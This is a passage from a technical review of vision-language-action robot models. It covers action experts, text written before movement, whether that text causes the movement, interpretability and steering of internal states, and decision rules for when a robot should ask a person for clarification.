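Most of the gain depends on up-to-date information about the movement. The lower rows may understate what a model could do without it, because JADE was trained only with a signal that was updated at each step.

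JADE takes 203 milliseconds per chunk when it runs its backbone ten times, compared with about 74 for π0.5. With two steps instead of ten, it takes 78 milliseconds and still averages 66.0% on RoboTwin, well above π0.5 with ten steps. Another version takes larger steps when its corrections are stable and smaller ones when they fluctuate. It averages about five steps and 132 milliseconds, and keeps nearly all of the ten-step success rate on RoboDojo.

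JADE restores some weight sharing, since the parameters that process the instruction now help shape the movement as it is generated. It does not restore the shared vocabulary, because the movement enters the backbone as continuous vectors. The expert still produces the final numbers, so the arm could not move without it. The experiments measure only movement, so they do not show whether the backbone can still hold a conversation when used this way.

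### A need of the task or a limit of present systems

Three arguments support a separate module: movements need exact numbers, robots need those numbers quickly, and a new module can disturb a trained backbone. Some of these arguments are likely to remain valid longer than others.

The need for exact numbers seems the weakest reason for a separate movement module. VLA-0 gained nothing from dividing the range of movement values into more than 1,000 steps. π0-FAST often failed to open the drawer, which takes precision, but it also moved slowly, so its coarser encoding may not be the cause.

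The disturbance of the backbone seems to come from the training method. Fang and colleagues could remove the protection once the expert had learned its task, the protection did harm in the Wall-OSS comparison, and JADE improved on π0.5 with the connection open. These results don't suggest that learning to move must damage a network's use of language.

The speed argument for a separate module is harder to dismiss, because developers could use faster hardware to run a larger backbone. If the backbone stayed the same size, hardware ten times as fast would cut π0-FAST's 750 milliseconds per chunk to 75, about what π0.5 needs now. But Driess and colleagues point out that the most powerful vision-language models have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, compared with PaliGemma's 3 billion. A robot has the same time to catch a cup sliding off a tray whatever the size of its network, so each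 increase in size renews the reason to leave the last stage of movement to a small module.

A single network can also save time by producing a whole chunk of actions in parallel. Driess and colleagues tested such a design, adapted from OpenVLA-OFT. It ran quickly and followed instructions well, but it performed worst of the models they compared at clearing a table. This result counts against the idea that action experts succeed only because they are fast. However, it comes from just one parallel design, and another, MM-ACT, did well on LIBERO with a shared vocabulary.

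A better test would give both designs the same backbone, data and time limit per chunk, and repeat the comparison at several sizes. If the parallel design caught up as hardware improved, the separate module would have been a way of coping with slow computers. If the separate module stayed ahead even when the time limit was generous, it would mean that a network built for words does some part of producing movement badly.

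## Text written before a movement

A vision-language-action model that can still produce text can use it for its own work. Several models first write what the robot should do next and then generate the movement with those words as part of their input. Brohan and colleagues tried this in 2023 with the version of RT-2 built on PaLM-E. They trained it for a few hundred more steps on robot examples with a short plan inserted before the numbers. For the instruction "I'm hungry", the correct output was "Plan: pick rxbar chocolate. Action:" and then eight integers. Since the model generates tokens in order, every integer depends on the plan as well as on the image:

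p(plan, a | o) = p(plan | o) × p(a | o, plan)

The evidence that writing a plan helped was a handful of examples. When someone asked for a drink, the model wrote a plan to pick up a can of 7up. Brohan and colleagues judged that the variant could handle more sophisticated commands, but they gave no success rates and didn't compare it with the same model writing no plan. In two of their examples, "Move all the objects together" and "Move the green objects together" led to the same plan, to move a green can near a green bag of rice chips. This is a sensible first step for either instruction, so it doesn't show whether the model distinguished between them.

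### Embodied chain-of-thought

Language models often solve harder problems if they write out intermediate steps first, a practice known as chain-of-thought. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted it to robots. Their model, ECoT, is a version of OpenVLA that writes six things before each command. For a robot that has just picked up a carrot, the text might run like this:

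| Step | What the model writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The instruction in other words | Put the carrot in the red bowl |
| Plan | All the steps | Go to the carrot, grasp it, go to the bowl, let go |
| Subtask | The current step, with a reason | The carrot is in the gripper, so go to the bowl |
| Move | A direction, with a reason | The bowl is to the right, so move right |
| Gripper | The gripper's position in the image | Pixel coordinates |
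| Objects | Names and outlines of visible objects | "Carrot" and the corners of a box around it |

ECoT generates about 350 tokens per command, compared with OpenVLA's seven. Only the last seven of ECoT's tokens control the arm, so the model has to finish generating the text before the arm can move.

Nobody had recorded what the operators were thinking, so Zawalski and colleagues had other models write the training text afterwards. One model described the scene and another located the objects. A program used the robot's movement over the next four time steps to pick one of 729 stock phrases, such as "move left". Gemini then received the instruction, the scene description and these phrases, and wrote a plan that fitted them. Labelling 2.5 million recorded moments took seven days.

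In this training text, the written direction always matches the movement that follows, because the program derived it from that movement. The network can therefore lower its penalty by using the words to predict the numbers.

The researchers ran 314 trials per policy on a real arm, half of them testing unfamiliar objects, instructions or spatial relations from a familiar camera position and the rest from an unfamiliar one, along with some ordinary tasks:

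| Policy | Familiar camera position | Unfamiliar camera position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, trained on the same recordings | 44% | 30% |
| RT-2-X, 55 billion parameters | 47% | 48% |
| OpenVLA writing only about subtasks | 48% | 48% |
| ECoT | 66% | 64% |

ECoT's gains over OpenVLA are 22 and 34 points, which average to the 28 points that Zawalski and colleagues report. Each success rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. With the familiar camera position, ECoT succeeded 88% of the time when told to put the edible object in the bowl, compared with 25% for OpenVLA. But ECoT did worse at putting a mushroom in a tall cup with the same camera position, succeeding 30% of the time compared with 80% for OpenVLA.

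Writing only about subtasks achieved much less than writing the full text, so directions and positions account for a large part of the gain. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *From Reasoning to Action* that a later model, ERVLA, similarly gained little from general descriptions of the task and more from text tied to the movement.

Unlike OpenVLA, ECoT was also trained on labels supplied by Gemini and the object detectors. Some of its gain over OpenVLA could therefore come from learning to predict these labels, whether or not the robot writes them while it works.

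Generating this text is slow. At OpenVLA's speed of 42 tokens a second, 350 tokens would take about eight seconds. Keeping the higher-level text fixed for five commands made ECoT 24% faster. Running two copies of the model, one updating the plan while the other moved the arm, made it 40% faster. Neither change lowered success in 25 trials. VLingNav, a navigation model that Kadam and Parsa describe, reasons explicitly only when necessary.

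Plans that aren't sentences can cause the same delay. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a planner that writes waypoints, which are positions for the robot to pass through. Writing seven waypoints takes 57 successive runs of the planner's backbone. On a real two-armed robot, the arms spent 71% of the running time waiting. If planning and moving never overlapped, each plan took about two and a half times as long to write as to carry out.

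### Short subtasks in π0.5

π0.5 writes much less. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, had it predict one short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then produce a chunk of movements with the action expert. It updates the subtask less often than the movements. With s for the subtask and ℓ for the person's instruction, the model is

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(s | o, ℓ) × π(a | o, s)

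The model chooses a movement using only the text it has just written and the camera images, not the original instruction. For example, if someone asks the robot to put away the dishes and the model writes "pick up the plate", it chooses the movement from that sentence and the images.

People labelled the subtasks in the robot recordings by hand. Expert users also guided a trained robot through household tasks by choosing each subtask, which gave the model examples of good choices. These examples made up only about 11% of the subtask examples for mobile robots, but the robot performed significantly worse without them.

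Black and colleagues then kept the movement part the same and varied where its instructions came from, testing the robot in mock homes it had not seen in training. The complete model did best, even better than when a human expert chose the subtasks. GPT-4, choosing from a list of common labels, did worst. It had suitable wording available, but the subtask also had to fit what the robot could see and do at that moment.

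The second-best version of π0.5 was trained to predict subtasks but acted directly on the original instruction, without writing any subtasks during the task. A model trained without subtasks did significantly worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from training on the text, which presumably taught the network to represent the stages of a task. Writing subtasks during the task helped further.

### Thinking between movements in Gemini Robotics 1.5

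Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, alternates between writing and moving. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, gives the example of sorting laundry by colour. The model first works out that white clothes go in the white bin and other clothes in the black one. It then chooses a step, such as picking up the red sweater, and describes a motion for it, such as bringing the sweater closer.

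*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a test in which a water bottle slipped from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left hand. The model then wrote about picking it up with the left hand. The model also moved on from "pick up" to "put in the bag" once the robot had grasped a tennis ball, without a separate program to detect success.

DeepMind ran the model with thinking switched on and off, and found that thinking led to a "sizable" improvement in progress on tasks with several steps. It suggests that writing helps because it splits a hard translation into two easier ones. The backbone is already good at turning images and a broad request into a specific phrase, and "move the gripper to the left" is easier to turn into motion than "sort the clothes".

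This text is of limited help on longer tasks. On eight such tasks, some of which required a web search or remembering an earlier arrangement of objects, the model's progress score reached at most 44%. When a separate model did the planning, scores were often near 80%. DeepMind attributes the difference to the movement model being smaller and trained mainly to produce movements.

### Whether the text causes the movement

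When a robot writes "move left" and then moves left, the text may not have caused the movement. The network could have inferred the direction from the image and used it to produce both. Zawalski and colleagues observed that ECoT's text often correlates strongly with its movements, but a common cause would produce the same correlation. They also warn that the model could write one plan and carry out another.

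Changing the text is a better test, and the ECoT study included this too. On three difficult kinds of task, ECoT succeeded 32% of the time without help. In new trials, a person could interrupt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT then rewrote the model's reasoning to match the remark, and the robot used the corrected text unchanged for five steps. Success rose by 48 percentage points. OpenVLA and RT-2-X, which received the remark as part of their instruction, improved less.

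This is good evidence that the text affects what ECoT does, but weaker evidence of how much, since every edit was meant to help and added information from a person who could see what was going wrong. A harder test would make the text false. For example, researchers could put a red and a blue cup on the table, instruct the robot to take the red one, and change "red" to "blue" only in the reasoning. If the arm went to the blue cup, the text would have overridden the instruction. If it went to the red cup, the network would have relied on the instruction and the image instead.

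In π0.5, the movement part never receives the instruction, so it can't follow the instruction in place of the text. But it can still rely on the image and ignore the text. The experiments behind LangForce showed that a policy can learn to ignore words if the scene alone usually predicts the task.

Deleting the text is a less clear test of whether it affects the movement than changing it. DeepMind's comparison shows that Gemini Robotics 1.5 does better when it writes, but writing also gives the network more computation before each movement. Researchers could separate the two effects by replacing the text with the same number of meaningless tokens, in a model trained with such tokens so that they don't disrupt its output. The π0.5 comparison shows that a robot can get much of the benefit even with no text present to affect its movements.

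### When the plan and the movement disagree

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that write a correct plan and then fail to carry it out. In one example, the robot was told to put alphabet soup and butter in a basket. The model wrote that it needed to pick up the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

Their policy was a version of π0 trained, with the method behind OneTwoVLA, to switch between text and movement. On familiar simulated tasks its plans were right 100% of the time, and most failures happened in the movement. The researchers added a check in four steps:

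1. The policy writes its next subtask.
2. It generates up to ten different sequences of movements for that subtask.
3. A simulator works out where each sequence would lead.
4. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the subtask, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

With this check, the policy succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials on familiar tasks. With a different camera angle and background, it succeeded in 45%, more than 17 points above the next-best method. On new combinations of familiar skills, checking ten candidates instead of one raised the success rate by 15 points. The network could therefore often produce a movement that matched its plan, but it did not do so reliably.

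Wu and colleagues do not report a mismatch rate, but their results allow a rough estimate. They found that the check improved success on familiar tasks by 8 points, which implies that without it the policy would have failed in 11% to 14% of trials, nearly always after writing a correct plan. The closest figure for real robots comes from *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, where the movement model failed to complete 9% of the subtasks that the separate planner gave it, or 13% with a weaker planner.

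These figures combine two different failures. If a robot writes "pick up the soup", reaches for the soup and drops it, the text may well have guided the movement. If it takes the cream cheese instead, the text did not control the choice of object. Neither source counts this second failure separately. Researchers could do so by recording which object the gripper approached, whether or not it picked it up.

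Better planning does not close this gap. Wu and colleagues suspect that larger and more varied training sets can widen it, because the policy then has more plausible movements to choose from, including more that don't fit the plan.

Ordinary training never directly rewards agreement. It teaches the model to write the recorded text and to produce the recorded movement, and leaves the connection between them to be learned along the way. Zhang and colleagues train for agreement itself. Their model, CoRAct, writes the intended motion and a waypoint, the place in the image where the gripper should end up. For one piece of text it generates several movements from different starting noise, and each receives the reward

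R = −Σₖ λₖ eₖ + λ exp(−d / τ)

The e terms measure how far the movement departs from the described shift, turn and gripper setting. To obtain d, another part of the model predicts the camera image after the movement, and a detector measures how far the gripper in that image is from the waypoint. The part that predicts the image never receives the text, so it can't copy the gripper's position from it. The λs and τ are constants that set how much each error counts.

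Training then leaves the network fixed and changes only the choice of starting noise. In the earlier example of an arm passing a cup, noise of 0.5 led to the right (+1) and −0.5 to the left (−1). If the text specifies the right, and the reward uses a single motion term with its constants set to 1, the reward is 0 for moving right and −2 for moving left. The average is −1, so moving right scores one point above average and moving left one point below, and training makes positive noise more likely after that text. Once trained, the robot needs only one sample per movement, whereas the check by Wu and colleagues generates up to ten.

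CoRAct did better than other models that reason in text, in simulation and on real robots, and its movements matched its text more closely. It could also follow reasoning supplied by a more powerful vision-language model in situations it had not been trained for, which is another case where changing the text changed the movement.

### Why this text is not an utterance

ECoT puts words and movements in one sequence, and experiments with edited text show that the words influence the movements. In that respect it is more integrated than the original RT-2, which produced words for some prompts and movements for others. But this doesn't mean that ECoT communicates, since only the network that wrote the text has to use it.

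Cohen and Perrault's planner makes a request only if the request would change what the hearer wants. ECoT, by contrast, writes its six steps in a fixed order whether or not anyone is in the room, and its training doesn't reward it for what a reader learns. Its developers added the text because it makes the robot move better.

ECoT writes text before every movement, but like OpenVLA, it lost the ability to answer ordinary questions. Zawalski and colleagues preserved that ability by co-training, but this did not improve the robot's movements. The co-trained version succeeded in 56% of 106 trials, compared with 69% for the original.

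The best objection is that people do read this text, and developers want them to. Parada presents the written thinking as a way to make a robot's decisions more transparent, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* lists trust and safety among the benefits, because a person can inspect what the robot is about to do. When ECoT failed to pick up a screwdriver, Zawalski and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. If a supervisor relies on the text and can answer it with a correction, the exchange starts to look like a conversation.

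A person may learn a lot from the text a model generates before a movement, and may even edit it, but the text's main purpose is to guide the movement. The text is closer to communication when OneTwoVLA pauses to generate a question about which vegetable a person wants, because the question is of no use without a reply.

Reading the text also helps a supervisor only to the extent that the text predicts the movement. It can expose a mistaken plan, like the one about the hammer, but it gives false reassurance when the plan is right and the movement is wrong. The robot that took the cream cheese, for example, had written a correct plan about soup. In DeepMind's tests with the better planner, wrong plans and failed movements were equally common, at 9% each. A supervisor reading the plans would have had no warning of the failed movements until the arm began to move.

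## How words steer movement inside the network

Editing the text that a robot writes before it moves can change the movement, but this doesn't show how the network connects the two. Words and movements might use the same parts of the network, so that whatever represents the word "slow" also slows the arm. Or they might share only the input and output stages, with different weights handling each in between. To find out, researchers examine the network's internal states, the vectors it computes at each layer.

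### Reading a state and changing it

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the internal states of a network whose own weights stay fixed. From a state h it computes a score for each possible answer, such as "bowl" or "plate", and picks the highest:

score = w · h + b

If the probe does well on new examples, the state contains the information, but the network may not use it. Suppose one number in h were 1 whenever the instruction contained "left", and every later layer multiplied that number by zero. A probe could detect the word perfectly, but changing the number would have no effect on the arm's movement.

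Researchers therefore also change a state while the network is running and compare the resulting movement with the original one. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simple version, which adds a multiple of w to the state at one layer. In both models tested, larger multiples generally produced larger changes in the movement. However, the probes in that experiment detected features of the movement, not the meanings of words.

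### Neurons for "slow" and "fast"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for word meanings in OpenVLA and π0-FAST, which both write movements as tokens. They studied the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after attention has combined information from several. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum:

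output = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Each neuron i has a fixed vector vᵢ and an activation fᵢ that depends on the input x. Because vᵢ has as many entries as the vector from which the network predicts its next token, the researchers could find the tokens that vᵢ makes most likely. For one neuron in π0-FAST, these tokens were all forms of "low", "lower" and "lowest".

Neurons with a recognisable theme were about as common in the robot model as in PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built on, even though robot training had rewarded only action tokens. Action tokens also appeared among the most likely tokens at every layer, most often in the last. The network therefore has no clear boundary between layers for words and those for movements.

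To test whether these neurons affect movement, Häon and colleagues fixed the activations of a few of them at a chosen value while the policy ran. On ten long simulated tasks, "fast" neurons in OpenVLA made the hand move 27.73% farther on average than "slow" neurons did. The effect ranged from slightly negative to 1.4 standard deviations, depending on the number of neurons and the value chosen. Neurons for "up" had about 12 times as much effect in the second half of the network as in the first.

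The researchers then fine-tuned π0-FAST on 75 recordings of a real robot arm carrying a toy penguin to a basket. The operators carried it at three heights, but the instruction was always "place penguin in basket". Activating six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths. In a second task, activating neurons for "slow" and "safe" produced the smallest movements. Adding the same words to the prompt had less effect, and activating six randomly chosen neurons had almost none. The fine-tuning instructions never mentioned height or speed, so the connection between these words and movements must have come from earlier training.

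Activating the "high" and "fast" neurons, however, changed the movement little, perhaps because the model's usual movement was already high and fast. The experiment had only ten trials per condition, and a single random set of neurons is a weak control. The results show that word meanings can affect movement inside the network, but not how much they normally do, since the researchers may have set the activations far above their usual values.

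### Encoded but without control

A network can also encode an instruction that the robot doesn't follow. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 (a later version of Nvidia's humanoid model) and two models that also learn to predict video.

| Model and setting | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
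|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| π0.5, real arm | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real arm | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The video-predicting models also reached for the original object in more than 96% of simulated trials. Yet in π0.5 and GR00T, a linear probe could identify the newly named object almost perfectly.

The probe used the average of the network's states at the positions of the instruction's words. Those words include the object's name, so the probe's success is less surprising than it sounds. The result shows that the network didn't erase the name, but not that the name reached the part that chooses a movement.

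Jiang and colleagues applied each model's final movement layer to its intermediate states to see what movement the network would have produced at those points. These predictions changed when the target changed, and even more when a random sentence replaced the instruction. The words therefore affected the movement, but usually not enough to redirect it to the right object.

Fine-tuning may explain part of the problem. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's states were similar whenever the instruction named the same object, whatever the scene, but afterwards the middle layers grouped them mainly by scene. Jiang and colleagues did not establish that this regrouping causes the failures. The regrouping does fit the explanation behind LangForce, that a network can ignore words if each scene in its training data comes with only one task. *LA4VLA* (2026) suggests another reason: the images change throughout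 a recording while the instruction stays the same, so the network gets far more varied examples of how movement depends on images than on words.

### How the instruction reaches the movement

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, traced the route by blocking attention between parts of a network. Cutting π0.5's action expert off from the text positions made almost no difference in three of four groups of LIBERO tasks, which might suggest that the words don't matter. But before the expert runs, the image positions can draw on the words inside the backbone. Blocking this earlier step as well gave a very different result:

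| What π0.5's expert could use | Several tasks in the same scene | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Images and text | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Only images, after mixing with the text | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| Only images, without mixing | 10.5% | 71.5% |

When one scene allowed several tasks, π0.5 depended almost entirely on the instruction, which reached the action expert through the image positions. This is good evidence of shared machinery, because the same internal states represented both the camera image and the instruction.

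It also complicates Jiang and colleagues' estimate that instruction positions contribute only 26% to 28% of what π0.5's expert receives through attention on LIBERO, and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Some of the contribution they count as visual may already include the instruction. In their tests on RoboTwin, a random sentence reduced π0.5's success by about a third, far more than one would expect from a 1.7% share.

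The results on the long tasks are harder to interpret. With no access to the words, the robot still succeeded in 71.5% of trials, so the images alone were often enough to identify the task. The drop to 39.0% probably has little to do with missing words. Blocking the text positions also removed a start marker and a line break. Averaged over the four groups, removing only the instruction's words lowered success by 1.3 points, while blocking all the text positions lowered it by about 14. Blocking attention can therefore disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to the meaning of what it removes.

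When Shi and colleagues blocked OpenVLA's text positions while the model generated movements, success fell to zero in all four groups. Images come before text in OpenVLA's input, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the text positions collect information from both while the image positions never contain the instruction. The researchers also blocked the fixed wording around the instruction, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction's meaning.

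### Which words matter

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the effects of different kinds of words in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered the instructions for 10,000 moments from recorded tasks, then replaced the state at one layer with the state from the unaltered run to see how much of the change in movement passed through that layer. Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had especially large effects. Naming an object that was not in the scene had much smaller effects.

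In GR00T, reversing a direction barely changed the overall pattern of internal states but strongly affected the movement. The size of a change inside a network therefore does not reliably indicate its effect on the robot. Wulff and Cangelosi measured how far the predicted movement departed from the recorded one, so they could show that a word influenced the movement but not that the arm would go the right way. They also relied mostly on a faster approximation of the replacement method. It matched the exact method closely for GR00T (correlation 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09), so their layer-by-layer results for π0.5 are unreliable.

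### Choosing a goal and producing the motion

The backbone and the expert seem to have different roles. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded the expert's internal states during one task and inserted them while the robot was doing another. π0.5 followed the path from the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs. In a test with a real arm, the researchers moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres after making the recording. When they inserted the recorded states, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. The states evidently represented a path to a fixed place rather than the goal of picking up a particular object.

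Grant and colleagues could make a robot choose the correct goal without any instruction by editing the backbone's states at the positions where the instruction would normally appear. This worked in four of the five models they tested. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate expert. Random edits of the same kind did not have this effect. So in models with an expert, language and movement share machinery for choosing a goal, but much of the machinery that produces the motion is separate.

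The split is less clear in some models. Inserting another task's states redirected SmolVLA and an earlier version of GR00T only slightly more than half the time.

### When in a task the words matter

An instruction's influence changes over the course of a task. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated LIBERO's instructions from English into nine other languages and tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. π0.5's average success rate fell from 96.9% in English to between 55% and 61% in the other languages. When several tasks shared a scene, it fell from 97.6% to 17% or less.

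To find the moments when words matter most, the researchers calculated how strongly small changes to the words and to the images would affect the next movement:

r = average effect of the words / average effect of the images

High values of r were concentrated in the steps where the internal states differed most between English and the other languages. Of 100 sampled failures, 53 first went wrong while the arm was moving to its target and 18 while it was grasping. These results suggest that the words matter most while the robot is selecting an object or a place.

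Dong and colleagues then corrected the states during a task by shifting them towards similar states from English demonstrations. Doing this only at the language-sensitive steps raised π0.5's success rate to between 80% and 82%, while correcting the same number of random steps gave 64% to 68%. Correcting every step worked about as well as correcting only the sensitive ones, so nearly all the benefit came from a limited part of each task. But the English states came from demonstrations of the benchmark's own tasks, so they may have supplied the goal without helping the network understand the foreign sentence. All these tests were in simulation.

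Action tokens can sometimes steer a robot when words fail. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026), π0-FAST always picked up the wrong block for two instructions that combined a colour and a shape. The researchers then inserted a few action tokens for movement towards the correct block and let the model complete the rest. It succeeded every time, although they had supplied less than a quarter of the tokens. A person chose the direction, so the model may still not have connected the description to the right block. Words and action tokens belong to the same vocabulary in π0-FAST, but they did not have equal influence over the arm.

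### Architecture or training data

Word neurons steer movement most clearly in OpenVLA and π0-FAST, which use one vocabulary and one set of weights for both words and movements. The clearest cases of an encoded instruction failing to control the robot come from π0.5 and GR00T, which have separate movement modules. These results don't establish that the modules cause the failures, because the researchers ran different tests on the two groups. Häon and colleagues did not activate word neurons in a model with a separate movement module, and Jiang and colleagues did not swap targets in a model that generates action tokens. π0-FAST's mistakes with the coloured blocks also show that a shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee that instructions control the robot.

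Training data may matter more. Shi and colleagues used the same π0.5 weights for all their groups of tasks and found that the instruction was essential in one group and often unnecessary in another. An existing route from words to movement can have little effect when the scene already suggests a familiar task, so a robot's ignoring an instruction in one scene doesn't prove that language and movement are separate throughout the network.

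For a fair comparison, researchers would train both designs on the same recordings, with several tasks for each scene, and run both tests on each model. If only the model with a separate expert module kept moving toward the wrong object, that module would probably be the cause.

### Whether learning to move changes what a model says

None of these experiments tests whether learning movements changes what a model says about them. Häon and colleagues come closest, finding that after fine-tuning on the DROID recordings, words common in the recordings' instructions appeared about 1.2 times as often among the tokens that π0-FAST's neurons favoured. But this finding doesn't measure the model's answers. The words were also part of the training input, so the change may have nothing to do with learning the movements.

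A model's internal text states can stay similar after robot training even when it loses the ability to answer questions, so measuring that similarity can't replace question-answering tests. Shi and colleagues found that robot training changed OpenVLA's text states much less than π0.5's, yet OpenVLA scored zero on most of Hancock and colleagues' question-answering tests.

A model could learn at least a little about verbs from movements. Li and colleagues estimated that recorded movements provide 0.059 bits of extra information about verbs, compared with 0.282 bits that only the images provide. Their language model had fixed weights, so its use of verbs could not change.

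Researchers could directly test whether learning to move changes what a model can say by training two copies of one vision-language model on the same images and text. One copy would also learn the matching robot movements, with enough ordinary text mixed in that it could still answer questions. Researchers would then ask both copies about unfamiliar objects, for example whether a half-full bottle would slide or tip over if pushed near the top. Learning to move would have had an effect if the copy trained on movements gave better answers, and lost this advantage when the movements in its training data were shuffled between recordings.

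## Speaking to people as one action among others

Speaking to a person can reveal what they want or change what they do, so Cohen and Perrault's planner treats a request as one more step in a plan. A robot built this way would choose between reaching for a cup and asking about it by comparing the expected results of each. Some recent systems can do part of this, but they learned it more from invented conversations and simulated users than from recordings of robots at work.

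### What a question is worth

Suppose that a robot's options at each moment form one set, which contains every movement it can make, every sentence it can say, and waiting. The robot isn't certain what the person wants, so let p(g) be the probability that they want g, given everything it has seen and heard. A movement x that ends the task then has the value

V(x) = Σ p(g) × r(x, g), summed over g

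where r is how good the result of x would be if the person wanted g. A question q does not end the task. It has a cost c, and the robot then chooses again with the benefit of the answer y:

V(q) = −c + Σ p(y) × (value of the best option after y), summed over y

Waiting has the same form, where y is whatever the robot may see or hear in the meantime. The robot takes the option with the highest value.

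For example, someone asks for "the cup" when two cups are on the table, and the robot is 60% sure which one they mean. The reward is +10 for bringing the right cup, −10 for bringing the wrong one, and −1 for asking a question whose answer tells the robot which cup they mean.

V(reach) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

V(ask) = −1 + 10 = 9

The robot should therefore ask. If its confidence is p, reaching is worth 20p − 10, so asking is better whenever p is below 95%. More generally, if success is worth R and a mistake costs L, asking is better when

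p < 1 − c / (R + L)

If the robot could easily put the wrong cup back, so that a mistake counted as −1 instead of −10, the limit would fall to 91%. Unreliable answers also make questions less valuable. A robot that misheard one answer in ten would gain −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 7 by asking, and the limit would be 85%. If the person would be happy with either cup, asking wastes their time because the answer cannot improve the result.

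Sometimes the best option is to wait, because people often add a detail after a pause. If the person adds nothing, the robot can still ask. If waiting two seconds carries a penalty of 0.2 and there is an even chance that the person will add "the red one", the expected value of waiting is −0.2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.3, slightly more than the 9 for asking at once.

This account covers only the choice between speaking and moving, not whether the same network produces both.

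### Starting before the sentence ends

Park, Jeong and Gong (2026), in *Premover*, measured what it costs a robot to wait for a complete instruction. Most tests hand the robot the whole instruction at the start. At the speed of ordinary speech, though, delivering the instruction takes up more than half of the total time on LIBERO. The researchers gave π0.5 its instructions word by word and varied when it could start moving:

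| When the robot starts | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| After the whole instruction | 97.9% | 8.17 s |
| Immediately | 73.1% | 6.87 s |
| When a learned gate allows it | 97.6% | 7.49 s |

The gate is a small network that takes π0.5's internal states as input and predicts whether the instruction so far is enough for the robot to start moving. It was trained on instructions in which a language model had marked the earliest word that identified the target and allowed a first movement.

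With the values from the cup example, starting immediately loses about 5 points to save 1.3 seconds. That would make sense only if each second were worth almost 4 points, when asking a question subtracts only 1. The gate saves about half as much time and loses almost no points. On a real arm, it cut the average time for five simple tasks from 60.5 to 49.7 seconds without lowering the success rate. But Premover can only wait or move, so it can't ask a question if the instruction is still ambiguous when the person stops talking.

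### A calibrated test for when to ask

An earlier system, KnowNo, decides when to ask by testing how certain a language model is about the next step. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, had the model propose four possible steps, to which a program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so KnowNo uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide how far to trust these probabilities:

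1. Someone labels the correct option in 400 example situations.
2. For each example, the program computes κ = 1 − f, where f is the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
3. The user chooses a success rate, such as 85%. In the basic version of the method, the program sorts the 400 values of κ from smallest to largest and calls the 341st of them q.
4. In a new situation, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

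If q were 0.8, the program would keep options with a probability of 0.2 or more. The robot would ask about two bowls with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and act without asking if they had 0.9 and 0.05.

The method guarantees that the correct option stays on the list in at least 85% of new situations, even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot asks more questions when the model is worse. GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters whatever they stood for, still met the target but would have needed help in 86% of situations, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

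The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same distribution as the 400 examples, the person answers correctly, and the text given to the model describes the scene accurately. It covers only the choice of a step. When a kitchen robot used KnowNo with a target of 85%, it chose correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks. Without any help, it completed 51%.

A simpler rule based on the same probabilities had to ask for help in 81% of the kitchen tasks to choose correctly as often as KnowNo, which asked much less often. But when a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, KnowNo asked for help in 92% of trials, even though its target success rate was only 75%.

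KnowNo lets the user choose how often the robot may be wrong, but it applies the same cutoff however serious the mistake would be. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls, and one is metal and could start a fire. KnowNo would treat that choice the same way as one that risked only misplacing a toy block. If the penalty for a mistake in the cup example were 1,000 instead of 10, the robot should ask unless it was more than 99.9% sure.

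Since 2025, researchers have also trained models to decide for themselves when to ask. These models lack KnowNo's guarantee, and training them requires data that robot recordings rarely contain.

### Why demonstrations contain few questions

According to *LA4VLA*, a typical demonstration consists of camera images, movements and an instruction. It does not include speech by the robot. The robot's remote operator usually knows which cup to fetch, so has no reason to ask anyone in the scene. Remote operation is already slow and expensive, as Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, and recording conversations together with movements would add to the cost.

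Another limitation of imitation is that behaviour cloning teaches a policy only how often operators took each action in a given situation, not what else they could have done. If operators never asked a question, the policy that best fits the data gives asking a probability of zero, even where a question would be worth 9.

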